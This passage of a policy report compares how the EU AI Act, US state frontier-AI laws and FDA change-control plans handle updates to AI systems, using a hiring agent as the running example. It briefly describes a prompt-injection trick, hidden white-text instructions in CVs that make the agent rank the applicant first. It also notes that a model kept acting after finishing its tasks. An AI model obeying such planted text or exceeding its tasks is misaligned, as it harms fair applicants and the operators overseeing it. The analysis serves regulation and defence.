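The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. It's unclear how much this exception helps with the hiring agent, whose model doesn't learn from use. Replacing that model is a single deliberate change, so the shop would probably have to rely on the more general words "foreseen or planned". It's also unclear how specific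 a plan must be. A shop that writes "We will move to newer models as they appear" has foreseen a change of model but hasn't described its effects.

A planned update to one AI system can cause problems in others that use its output. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. A's vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores with a different distribution from the one their vendors tested, and C may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed C itself. Under the Act, each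 system is assessed separately, so it's unclear who, if anyone, has to reassess the combination.

The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", for which high-risk systems have a separate, regulated route. If the shop begins a staged rollout by sending 1% of real applications to a substantially modified hiring agent, it probably can't treat this as exempt pre-release testing. It should either use the regulated route or finish the new assessment before the rollout begins.

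### The EU code for the most capable models

Model providers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with *systemic risk* (the most capable general-purpose models), not to AI systems built on them. The Code therefore doesn't cover a new prompt in the shop's agent, but it may cover further training of the underlying model.

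The triggers described earlier for updating OpenAI's risk reports come partly from the Code. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may also run evaluations that are lighter than a full reassessment when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The results help it decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report.

The Code requires less of a provider whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Besides the exemption from six-monthly updates, the provider need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report for such a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It also does not need independent outside evaluators if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one that has been shown to comply. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an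 encyclopaedia article, reports that whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark results.

Comparable benchmark results are weak evidence that two models are similarly safe. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for example, matched on one safety test and differed on another. The exemption is also somewhat circular, because the provider has to test a model fairly thoroughly to know that it needs less testing.

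### California, New York and Illinois

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's law, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

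The law requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it carried out under its own published framework, but doesn't prescribe any test, so the framework determines how much testing a modified model gets. The developer also decides what "substantially modified" means, because its framework has to describe how it makes that judgement. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports but don't need a framework, so they can apply the phrase without explaining how.

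OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law. The framework sets out when OpenAI updates reports on models covered by EU law, but has no separate test for California's phrase. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so California may not be able to enforce a trigger in the voluntary policy.

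Companies that define their own trigger for reassessment can choose a definition that few updates meet. The law limits this by requiring a large developer to follow the framework it publishes and, if it materially changes the framework, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that government bodies can check their claims. That argument is stronger when the published definition is precise enough to check.

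New York uses the same trigger and also lets the developer define it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large developer must describe its approach "in detail". If it doesn't comply with its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it after material changes, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, so a change to the model doesn't affect it.

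Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern, and it doesn't define "substantial" either, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It adds an annual audit, in which an independent auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the requirements on frameworks and transparency reports (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, engrossed text). An auditor could therefore ask why the developer treated a particular update as minor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

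These laws don't apply to the shop. In New York, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A separate California law covers generative AI systems and services more broadly. It requires developers to publish documentation of their training data before releasing a system or a substantial modification of one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, but this requirement doesn't oblige anyone to rerun a test.

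### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a change which could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

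1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change specifically enough for someone to verify it.
2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer states how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria, release the update and inform users.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

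Suppose the maker of a tool like System A wants to recalibrate it every year. The description would limit the change to recalibration on data from recent adult surgical patients, with the same inputs and outputs. The protocol might require testing on patients whose data was not used in the recalibration. It might also require that the share of high-risk patients the tool detects fall by no more than two percentage points in any age group. The impact assessment would cover the expected gain for elderly patients, the risk of lower accuracy for younger ones, and the effect on other systems that use the score.

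The manufacturer can't use this plan to extend the tool to children, because that changes the intended use. Adding a language model that explains each score is also outside the plan, because it isn't in the description. The manufacturer has to decide under the ordinary rules whether a change outside the plan needs a new application. The manufacturer can't release a recalibrated version under the plan if it fails the two-point test. Loosening the test to three points would change the plan itself, which generally requires a new application.

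The main difference from the EU is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so its plan may have no outside reviewer until an authority investigates.

### Four changes to the hiring agent

CERRE lists kinds of change that could alter a high-risk system's risks, including new or fine-tuned models, revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, added tools, and reconfigured filters. It offers the list as material for future guidelines, so a change on it isn't automatically substantial. The second column below is therefore a judgement about how the definition would probably apply.

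| Change | Hiring agent under the EU AI Act | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Probably substantial if accuracy or bias shifts, unless the first assessment planned for it | The vendor reports on its new model. The shop has no duty |
| Prompt | Unclear. It depends on the effect, and a short edit can have a large one | No duty for the shop. Unclear for a vendor that changes its own default prompt |
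| Tool | A bug fix is probably maintenance, while a new function or data source may be substantial | No duty for the shop. Unclear if a vendor's tool greatly extends what its model can do |
| Classifier | Unclear, even if the change makes the product safer | No duty for the shop. Unclear for the vendor, because the model's weights stay the same |

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its legal effect. Adding the line "prefer candidates with an unbroken work history" to the hiring agent's prompt changes neither the code nor the purpose of ranking applicants, but it may rank parents who took time off lower. If so, it affects compliance with the requirements on bias and could count as a substantial modification. Correcting a spelling mistake in the same prompt almost certainly would not count as one, although the shop might need a test to be sure the correction had no effect.

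If the vendor switches the model name that the shop uses to a different model, it may be unclear who is responsible. The Act makes a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, but the vendor has changed only its own general-purpose model, possibly without knowing that anyone uses it for hiring. The shop remains the provider of the agent, so it is probably responsible. Using a pinned snapshot at least lets the shop choose when to reassess.

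When a classifier changes, the state laws are hardest to apply to the vendor. After Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier in August 2026, users could get much more help with biology from Fable 5, although the model's weights had not changed. Whether that makes Fable 5 a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model depends on whether the developer's framework counts safeguards as part of the model.

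The regimes also differ in how they treat small changes that add up. The EU definition refers back to the initial conformity assessment, so small declines should count together once they take the product outside what the provider first assessed. The state laws compare a modified version with "an existing frontier model" but don't specify which version, so a developer could compare each update only with the previous version.

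### Do broad triggers delay safety fixes?

Suppose applicants discover that the hiring agent ranks them first if they hide an instruction in white text on their CVs. Within a day, the shop trains a new classifier that detects the trick. If it is a substantial modification, the shop has to complete another conformity assessment before releasing it, and applicants can keep using the trick in the meantime. A provider that expects this delay may make fewer improvements, or save them up for one large release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a fault.

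The wording of the AI Act partly supports this objection, because its definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, whether or not they make it worse. The Blue Guide is more lenient. Its test is whether the level of risk has risen or the hazard has changed, and it treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A fix that only reduced risk would probably pass that test. But fixes rarely have only one effect. Anthropic's June 2026 classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, and a new CV filter could similarly reject genuine applicants whose files have unusual formatting, perhaps because they use software for blind people. An update should therefore not be exempt from testing just because it is meant as a safety fix.

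A plan approved in advance answers much of the objection because the shop does the slow work before the emergency. The plan only has to describe the kind of fix, so the shop needn't have predicted the white-text trick. For example, the plan could allow the shop to retrain the classifier on newly discovered tricks if the new version catches at least 95% of a separate set of attacks and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of genuine CVs in each of five groups of applicants. By the earlier rule for zero failures, blocking none of 300 genuine CVs from each group would be enough to support the second condition. Once the shop has collected those 1,500 CVs, the test might take an hour.

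Plans work less well for a switch to a new model, the change that breaks the most. The shop can't describe the behaviour of a model that its vendor hasn't released yet. It can set acceptance tests, but a new model may fail in ways that they don't cover, as GPT-5.6 did when it kept acting after finishing its tasks. A regulator would have good reason to reject a plan that allowed any future model, and a provider that approves its own plan should be equally strict. A new kind of safeguard would also fall outside the plan.

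In those cases, the shop can often reduce the harm without releasing anything new. It can return to the version it last assessed, or pause the automatic ranking and have people read the CVs while it completes the assessment. A rollback works only if the vendor still offers the old model, so the shop should check the model's retirement date before relying on one.
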